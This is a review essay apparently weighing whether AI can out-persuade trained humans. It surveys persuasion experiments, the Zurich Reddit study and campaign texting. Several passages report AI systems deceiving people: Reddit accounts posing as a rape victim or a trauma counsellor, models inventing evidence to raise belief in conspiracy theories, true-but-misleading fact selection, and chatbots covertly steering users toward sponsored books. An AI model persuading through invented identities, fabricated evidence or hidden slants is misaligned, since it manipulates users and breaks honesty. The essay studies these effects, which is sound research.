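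| Tell a stranger the password to their employer's network | Yes, if they could lose their job |
| Send their savings to a fraudster | Yes |

Testing the prediction also requires comparing AI with trained humans. Con artists already talk people out of their savings, so an AI that did the same would refute the prediction only if it succeeded clearly more often with similar targets. Nobody can ethically run that experiment, and the best con artists would be unlikely to volunteer for it.

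### Deals that benefit both sides

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people to act is to find an action that really is good for them and show them why. If an AI could choose actions that also benefited itself, it could gain a great deal without tricking anyone or getting them to act against their interest. Binder regards this as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could be, and expects even that bound to be well above the human level.

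Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate in the 1950s. Johnson's two predecessors as Democratic leader had little formal authority, and both lost their seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee places as tradable. He persuaded senators to exchange places so that each got one they valued more, and he arranged swaps of votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they wanted what he could arrange. An AI with information about what millions of people want could search for such trades on a far larger scale.

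Binder's argument doesn't contradict the prediction as worded, because people who accept a good deal are acting in their own interest. But it weakens the reassurance that Narayanan and Kapoor draw from the prediction, because Binder describes a way of turning intelligence into power that the prediction doesn't cover.

Binder's deals can leave everyone worse off. If an AI offers each of 1,000 people a deal worth $100, and every accepted deal adds to the AI's power in a way that costs each of them 20 cents, then anyone who accepts gains $99.80 from that decision. If they all accept, each gains $100 but loses $200. Whether they have acted against their own interest depends on whether we judge each choice separately or all of them together. The prediction seems to be about separate choices, so this example wouldn't contradict it.

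Binder gives no measurements, and the Johnson example may be less general than it looks. Johnson held an office with committee places to distribute, while an AI without money or status has less to offer. *Levels of superpersuasion* makes this objection, but also notes that many people already seem to run their lives on a chatbot's advice, so an AI does have something they value. People with AI tools of their own could look for the same deals, and rival AIs could offer better terms. Binder accepts that competition might limit how much any one AI gained, but doubts that the competition would stay even.

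### Can anyone find the human limit?

The AI Futures Project has pointed to Steve Jobs and Ronald Reagan as exceptional persuaders, but sceptics answer that famous persuaders usually succeeded once, in conditions that suited them. According to *Levels of superpersuasion*, Jobs's charm had little effect beyond selling computers and phones, and Rasputin's hold over the Russian royal couple depended largely on their belief that he could heal their son. If 10,000 ambitious people each have a one in 1,000 chance of rising to prominence through circumstances alone, about ten will do so, and their biographers will probably credit all ten with exceptional charm.

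*Slightly super persuasion will do*, another LessWrong post, replies that seizing an opportunity is itself a skill. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could also wait, or back many human proxies and drop the ones who made no progress. The post also points out that Lenin and Hitler wrote down their plans years before carrying them out. This is good evidence that ambition and persistence matter, but weaker evidence about persuasive talent. The post admits that most people with similar ambitions failed, and some of them may have been just as persuasive.

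Johnson is a better example than Jobs or Reagan because others held the same post and achieved much less. But he is only one man in one institution. Nobody has identified a group of persuaders comparable to superforecasters, who outperformed other forecasters from one year to the next.

That absence is weak evidence against such talent, because finding it would take a very long time. If one persuader moves listeners by 10 points on average on a 100-point scale, another moves them by 12, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 1,600 conversations with each persuader for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 15 minutes per conversation, that is about ten weeks of full-time work for each persuader. A search among 2,000 volunteers, like the one that found the first superforecasters, would take centuries of working time.

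An AI can hold 1,600 conversations in an afternoon, so researchers can measure its average effect much more precisely than any individual human's. In practice, they compare AI with the average of a group of experts. Nobody has identified the most persuasive human, and an AI that beats the experts' average may still be less persuasive than that person.

### Obstacles to measurement

The choice of human opponents affects any result. According to the Manifold post, earlier claims of superhuman persuasion rested on comparisons with bored undergraduates. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, 2026) instead uses elite debaters and professional canvassers, but neither group makes a living by getting people to harm themselves.

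People also behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a chatbot. An experiment that tells participants whether they are talking to an AI or a human therefore measures the effect of that label as well as the quality of the arguments. The label's effect is a real advantage for AI when users know they are talking to a chatbot, but it isn't a sign of greater skill.

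A change in attitude may not lead to a change in behaviour. The models that Costello and colleagues tested could raise participants' belief in conspiracy theories, but this had little effect on the mock social media posts they then wrote. When the models argued against the theories, the posts improved a lot. Hackenburg's study did measure behaviour, using real donations to charity, but Linch points out that the sums were fractions of a pound.

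The effect may also fade. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on a large election experiment, reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month. The immediate effect matters most to a fraudster who needs a bank transfer today, but the remaining third is the relevant figure for a campaign that starts a month before an election.

Participants in experiments have already agreed to listen. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion" and suspects that people who sign up don't hold their views very strongly. Simon thinks getting somebody's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. If a chatbot moves its listeners by 10 points but only one person in fifty will talk to it, the average shift among everyone it contacts is 0.2 points. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include winning attention, and by that definition an experiment that pays people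 to listen leaves out much of the skill.

Most experiments let the AI argue unopposed. On Manifold, when one side tried harder, the other tried harder in response. A message that works well in a laboratory may have little effect in an election where both parties use the same model.

Ethical limits are the most serious obstacle to testing the prediction. Costello and colleagues could promote conspiracy theories partly because later corrections reversed the effect, but a correction can't return someone's savings or undo a crime. Researchers can only test persuasion that causes small or reversible harm, even though the prediction matters mostly because of large harms.

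Some tests also underestimate what AI can do. When Costello and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, it almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, so its result reflects refusal more than lack of ability. Hackenburg and Tappin, who tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, concluded that training and instructions aimed at persuasion were likely to matter more than other improvements to the models. An ordinary chatbot may therefore be much less persuasive than the same model after someone has trained or instructed it to persuade.

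Persuasion studies, like forecasting tests, lag behind new models. Linch notes that research published before June 2026 covered only models from 2024 and 2025. If newer models persuade better, older findings of an AI advantage probably still hold, but older findings of no advantage are weak evidence about current systems.

### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided several of these problems by running an experiment without telling anyone. They used AI accounts to post in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months. The researchers counted how often the comments earned a "delta", which users award to a comment that has changed their view. In some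 comments the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

In *When the bots came to debate*, Eagleman reports success rates of 17% for ordinary AI comments, 18% for comments tailored to the user's age, location and politics, and 9% for comments from a model trained on the forum's past winners. The human average is about 3%, but it includes everyone who comments, however casually, so it is a poor measure of how the trained humans in the prediction would perform.

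Linch compares the result with an OpenAI test of the same model, GPT-4o, in which paid raters put its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. On the Reddit forum itself, the model reached the 98th percentile. This suggests that OpenAI's test understated the model's ability, though on Reddit it could also support its arguments with invented life stories. Tomaino's finding that people are reluctant to argue with a chatbot can't explain the model's success there, because users thought they were arguing with people.

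Linch regards the experiment as more realistic because it was unethical, since people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie and hide their use of it. This is a fair point about deception, but the forum's members had come to have their views challenged, which makes them unusually willing listeners, and they didn't have to give up anything to award a delta.

None of the users had agreed to take part. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments, but told the moderators that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission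 in another Swiss canton, told Swissinfo that the team had deliberately broken the rules on which the forum's members base their trust, and called the study's scientific quality "more than dubious".

The secrecy also made the results harder to check. The researchers left their names off the draft, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, and scrapped the study after the backlash.

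## Experiments that compare AI and human persuaders

The Zurich researchers compared AI with whoever commented on a Reddit forum, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained humans. Controlled experiments have gradually come closer to comparing AI with trained humans. Until early 2025, the results mostly suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. By mid-2026, AI had clearly outperformed champion debaters and professional fundraisers in text conversations.

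### From a draw to a lead

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an analysis by Huang and Wang that pooled 121 experiments with early AI systems. AI matched humans at changing attitudes and behaviour but was worse at changing people's intentions. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies of language models with 17,422 participants. They found no detectable difference between AI and humans, with AI ahead by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09).

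The experiments behind this average differed widely. Of the 12 comparisons in the analysis, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven showed people a single written message instead of letting them talk with the persuader. The average is therefore weak evidence about how well later models persuade people in conversation.

AI was already more persuasive than humans in one of the seven studies. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted during it with a persuader, either another participant or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was secretly told to argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. Human persuaders also earned money for succeeding.

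People chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a human did. Some of them would have got the question wrong anyway, so a better measure is how far accuracy fell below the 70.2% scored by people who took the quiz alone. It fell by 7.8 points when humans argued for wrong answers and by 15.1 points when Claude did. Wrong answers cost participants money, so this is one of the few experiments in which an AI got people to act against their own interest.

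Claude's opponents were untrained, however, and wrote only about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Claude's lead in getting people to follow its advice also shrank, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. After people confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they became much less likely to follow its advice, which did not happen with human persuaders. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the same humans. Clark reported the original experiment in Import AI under the heading "Superpersuasion is here", which was premature because Claude had only beaten amateurs.

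### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied which features of an AI make it persuasive, without comparing it with humans. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, they varied the model, its training and its instructions. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, so experiments with single messages understate what a chatbot can do. (Humans presumably do better in conversation too.)

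Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructing it to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than both. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average, although many people fear this kind of targeting most.

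Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different further training. The researchers also trained a model to pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies. With its help, a free model small enough to run on a laptop matched one of the GPT-4o versions. A government or company therefore can't rely on owning the largest computers to keep persuasive AI to itself.

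Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the more persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, but almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling one model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on the study, said, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Accuracy may fall because a model that has to make many factual claims runs out of accurate ones.

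Experiments during election campaigns, published in Nature in December 2025, found smaller effects in the US. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot supporting either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. Science in Poland quotes Czarnek, one of the researchers, as saying that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. These effects were about four times those of political advertising in 2016 and 2020.

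Among more than 1,500 voters in Canada, the effect was almost three times as large as in the US, but it fell by more than half when the chatbot could not use facts. Scimex reports similar effects in an experiment in Poland. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect in a real campaign could be different. The comparison with advertising is also weak evidence of AI's skill, because whether a human or an AI is talking, a voluntary conversation should be more persuasive than a short advert.

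### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) directly compared AI instructed to supply facts with human experts. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which the persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

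In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten UK policies from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

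The first experiment had three groups of human persuaders. The first was a random sample of 132 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The second was the 87 people who had done best in a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policies, picking the ones they expected to argue best.

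For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching. The third tested 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except the random sample, the best persuader won £1,000 and the next three won smaller prizes.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Pay | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points, 95% interval) |
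|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | None | £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 13 tournament conversations, 4 days' notice | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Debaters | 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Debaters after coaching | As above, plus 8 hours of coaching | £30 an hour, plus about £10 per conversation | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
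| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice of the policies | £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points, over 50% more than the debaters did before coaching. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group. AI also outperformed the humans on all ten policies.

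Most of the effect was temporary. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the true effect could easily be zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points.

The tournament is the closest thing so far to a search for the persuasion equivalent of superforecasters. Its winners were later about 50% more persuasive than the random sample, though they also had more practice and better pay. No human persuader appeared to be more persuasive than the AI. The highest estimate for an individual human was 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the first two experiments.

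This doesn't show that AI is better than the best human persuader. The debaters held only about 18 conversations each in the first experiment, far too few to identify an exceptional individual. From the spread of results, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that another tournament winner would have a 0.09% chance (about one in 1,100) of beating the AI. The winners were roughly the top tenth of entrants, so about one entrant in 11,000 would beat it. If the same rate held in a country with 55 million adults, 5,000 of them would. The estimate depends on the far end of a curve fitted to 87 people and could be badly wrong, but it is a reason not to call the result superhuman persuasion.

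### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Before the second experiment, the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped. When the researchers compared the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

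The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' pace and reply length. In the first experiment, the debaters had typically taken 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. Under the new limits, the AI wrote about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds. It did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

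Slowing the AI reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, AI had no significant advantage. Listeners rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for argument strength and for how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for how enjoyable and understanding it was.

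This is good evidence that the quantity of information gave AI most of its lead, but it doesn't show why. Someone who reads 37 claims may be more likely to find one that matters to them, or may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Long messages might also leave less opportunity to think of objections. The researchers reduced length and speed together, so the experiment can't show the effect of either alone.

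Liu and colleagues had a different explanation, that Claude persuaded people partly by using emphatic words such as "completely". But in the contest with experts, AI used fewer of these words than the humans and still won. A more personal approach didn't help the humans catch up either. In most of their conversations, they said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied on facts.

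### Whether speed counts

Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much their prediction allows for small human weaknesses such as limited patience, and slow typing seems to be another such weakness. At their pace, the debaters would have needed almost nine minutes to write a reply as long as the AI's. The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, which suggests that it understood how to change minds no better than they did.

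The rules of the contest also slowed the humans down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, to stop people using AI-written text, and did not let the humans type while waiting for a reply. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows humans to work in teams and use simple automated tools. Four people with a searchable library of prepared paragraphs could probably send 300 relevant words in a minute or two, but nobody has tested such a team.

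The case for counting speed is that chess programs also win by calculating fast, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept chess as a clear victory for machines. They argue that such speed helps little in forecasting, but it evidently helps a lot in persuasion by text. Whatever gave AI its lead, people could be moved much further than the debaters moved them, so the debaters were not close to the limit on changing opinions in a text conversation, even if a better-equipped team might be.

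AI may be close to the limit of how much text it can usefully add to a conversation. It wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation, which take about eight minutes to read at a normal speed. Twice as much text would take 16 minutes, longer than the conversation lasted. Adding claims also seems to have diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 for each doubling, so another 2.6 points would take 37 more claims. Future models will probably have to choose their claims better instead of making more of them.

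AI's lead could also be smaller in spoken conversation, which is how canvassers usually work. A person who talks for half of a 14-minute conversation can say about 1,000 words, roughly four times as many as the debaters typed. A talking AI could not say many more words than that without speaking too fast to follow. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to text, and that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

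### Whether the claims have to be true

If the number of claims matters most, an AI might be able to persuade people of almost anything. In the contest with experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

Costello and colleagues tested this with conspiracy theories that people were unsure about, 91% of which were false according to an automated fact-check. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for a theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version, with safeguards, had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Large changes were more common in the direction of the truth. Belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory,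 but for only 7% of those who heard the case for it.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points when assigned to promote a theory, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when assigned to argue against one. The model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model still raised belief by almost two-thirds as much as it had without the instruction, because it selected true but misleading facts. Telling a model to be truthful helps a lot, but a fact-checker who examines each claim separately could miss much of the remaining deception.

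The researchers also gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories and lowered belief by 14.0 points. Since only one of the four models did this, protection against false persuasion seems to depend on developers' choices rather than on people's ability to recognise lies.

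These experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled propagandist. The participants had also chosen theories they already half believed, and people are presumably easier to persuade of those than of theories they have rejected.

### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers recruited from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After talking with either the AI or a canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

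Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The interval for the difference runs from 11.3 to 18.1 pence, so Claude's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio is less certain, since the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. When people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

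Linch thinks the study substantially overstates this result, because the sums were fractions of a pound and decisions about real donations may work differently. The objection is fair, since AppcoUK had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and people may guard their own £36 much more carefully than a £1 bonus they have just received. The experiment does show that AI's lead over professionals extends to what people do, not just what they say they believe, although giving a few pence to a children's charity isn't clearly against anyone's interest.

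In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with a chatbot increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

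Different kinds of conversation worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies produced the most signatures, at 23.7 points. The chatbots also got most of their additional signatures from people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions changed most among people who did not.

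This makes it harder to extrapolate from the debaters' experiments, since the method that won there may not be the best way to get people to act. Opinions and actions may still be related, though. All eight strategies were about equally effective at getting signatures, and a correlation is hard to find among eight results that are so close together.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot steers people who haven't asked for an argument. People chose an ebook to receive from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine, 22.4% picked a sponsored book. With a chatbot that promoted those books, 61.2% did, and most people did not notice the steering. Explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect.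 The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average no worse than the others, and people probably lost little by choosing them. The study also compared the chatbot only with a search engine, not with a human bookseller.

### How close the experiments come to the prediction

The table shows which parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction each experiment tests.

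| Experiment | Trained human opponents? | Outcome | Against the person's interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, quiz | No, paid amateurs | Action | Yes, for small sums |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK policies | Yes | Opinion | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Yes | Action | Barely |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | None | Action | No |
| Salvi and colleagues, ebooks | None | Action | Unclear |
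| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | None | Belief | Arguably, when the theory is false |

None of the experiments combines trained opponents with an action against the listener's interests, so they don't refute the prediction as worded. In the quiz, which is the closest test of self-interest, Claude reduced people's accuracy almost twice as much as the amateurs did. This suggests that AI can keep its advantage when listeners lose money by agreeing. But people still rejected more than half of Claude's wrong answers, and they trusted it less after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. Someone deciding whether to hand over their savings would have more reason to be suspicious and more time to ask a friend.

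Researchers could run a closer test without lasting harm. They could give each participant £50 to keep, have experienced salespeople and an AI each try to sell an overpriced warranty, and refund everyone who bought it. If the AI sold clearly more warranties than a well-equipped sales team, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

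## Persuasion through scale, repetition and relationships

Short experimental conversations may be the wrong test of AI's influence. An AI no more persuasive than a decent salesperson could still gain influence by reaching millions of people at once, returning to the same subject for months, or becoming an adviser or companion whose claims people accept without checking. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI won't be much better than trained humans in a single conversation, AI could still turn intelligence into power through persuasion.

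### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, ran the most direct test of this idea in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation openly meant to persuade them.

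Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are about 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla infers that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because the experiments assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on its users in ordinary life.

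If the three groups were the same size, the 95% margin of error for a comparison between two of them is about 0.09 standard deviations, or less after adjusting for people's earlier answers. Given the small effect measured, stealth persuasion may have had no effect, but its true effect is probably below 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the effect of the open conversation.

The result has at least two possible explanations. Stealth persuasion may be strong, but the policy rarely comes up. If one user in ten discussed it with the stealth chatbot, and those users moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. Or stealth persuasion may be weak, so that most users discussed the policy but the chatbot's hints moved each of them only slightly.

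Other experiments favour the first explanation. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes one in which people discussed how to divide a public budget with a chatbot that had a hidden political slant. Republicans who got a liberal chatbot gave more to education and welfare and less to public safety. About half of the participants noticed the slant, but noticing didn't protect them. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, hidden promotion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. In both experiments, people had come to the chatbot with the decision it was meant to influence. The ebook participants also probably cared less about which book they got than Kalla's participants cared about their politics, so the comparison is not exact.

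A hidden slant is therefore likely to matter most on subjects where people regularly ask for advice, such as shopping. Kalla's inference seems right for most political opinions, but it is less convincing for voters who ask a chatbot which candidate to choose.

### Reaching millions of people

A persuader that reaches everyone needs only a small effect on each person, and a chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how US campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections gave language models approved material and had them text voters, record what the voters cared about and sometimes try to change their minds. This let the campaigns talk with far more voters than their staff and volunteers could reach. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", used a chatbot as another way to make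 people feel listened to.

The trouble is that most people don't answer. Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign replied to its chatbot. If everyone who replied moved by 21 points, as people did in Kalla's open conversation, and nobody else moved at all, the average shift among targeted voters would be

0.017 × 21 = 0.36 percentage points

Reply rates and definitions of a reply both vary. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells AI texting to campaigns, gives higher figures in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). He says 5 to 10% of people respond, and 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, summarises a feature in Science in which 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. The table applies the same 21 points to each figure.

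| Source | What people did | Share of those contacted | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Replied to one campaign's chatbot | 1.7% | 0.36 |
| NPR | Replied to Vector Political's texts | 5 to 10% | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| NPR | Exchanged ten or more texts with its chatbot | 0.5 to 2% | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| 虎嗅网 | Agreed to discuss politics with an AI | 0.9% | 0.2 |

The highest figures are the least realistic, because many replies are presumably short or ask the sender to stop. Santalucia also says his firm sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts.

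Even 0.36 points is probably too high. The calculation assumes that a voter who answers a text reads as attentively as a study participant, though texting bots write only a sentence or two at a time. It also assumes that the voters who reply don't already support the candidate, that the effect lasts until election day, that the other side has no chatbot of its own, and that a vote is as easy to change as an opinion on one economic policy. In the 2024 US election experiment, chatbots moved likely voters towards the opposing candidate by only 2.3 to 3.9 points. With a 1.7% reply rate, that averages 0.04 to 0.07 points per voter texted.

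Such numbers can still decide a close election. In a district with 300,000 voters, 0.36 points is about 1,070 people. If they all switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by about 2,140 votes. But campaigns already have other ways to win 1,070 votes, so a fairer question is whether AI can win them more cheaply. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Saving a quarter to a half of the cost per persuaded voter would be useful, but it would hardly give campaigns a new kind of power. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* adds that traditional methods are currently easier to expand.

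The company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to send texts, because its users come to it. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports that surveys put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information between 8% and 40%, depending on the wording. If every chatbot those people used had the same hidden slant and moved each of them by the 1 point that Kalla measured, the average shift among all adults would be between 0.08 and 0.4 points. Slanting every chatbot would achieve, at best, about as much as persuading the few people who answer a campaign's texts.

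Better arguments do little to remove this limit. If an AI became twice as persuasive in conversation and its reply rate stayed at 1.7%, the average shift would rise from 0.36 to about 0.7 points. Getting 10% of people to talk would raise it to 2.1 points with no improvement in the arguments. David Rand, who worked on several of the large persuasion experiments, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that getting people to engage with a chatbot in the first place is a high bar. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most studies force people to see the AI's message and ignore whether they accept being contacted by an AI at all.

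### The missing evidence from elections

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we would see it working, and that we don't. His main example is the 2026 midterms. By early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that spending on AI ads reached $137 million in October and that over 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI. In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, Deck (2026) puts the final total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 elections, and says that Republican-linked groups produced 90% of the ads.

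The Republicans lost badly. Tadepalli says campaigns admitted the ads weren't very effective, and that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He argues that if AI messages had won people over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls.

This is good evidence against a very large effect. If AI had moved the whole electorate by the 13 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in conversations, somebody would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against effects below a point. Polls go wrong because some kinds of people don't answer them, pollsters misjudge who will vote, and undecided voters decide late. Polls missed by a similar amount in 2020, when campaigns had no persuasive chatbots. If AI had given Republicans 0.36 points in 2026, the polls would have underestimated Democrats by about 4.4 points without it instead of 4,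 and nobody could detect that difference. The last polls would also have reflected any persuasion that happened before them, so that persuasion would not have widened the gap between polls and results.

The ads are also a poor test of what AI does best. Viewers skip or half-watch AI-made videos just as they do other videos, and AI mainly makes them cheaper to produce. AI's advantage over human experts came from answering people with many relevant facts, which a 30-second ad can't do. The texting campaigns are a better test, and their low reply rates are probably the strongest part of Tadepalli's case.

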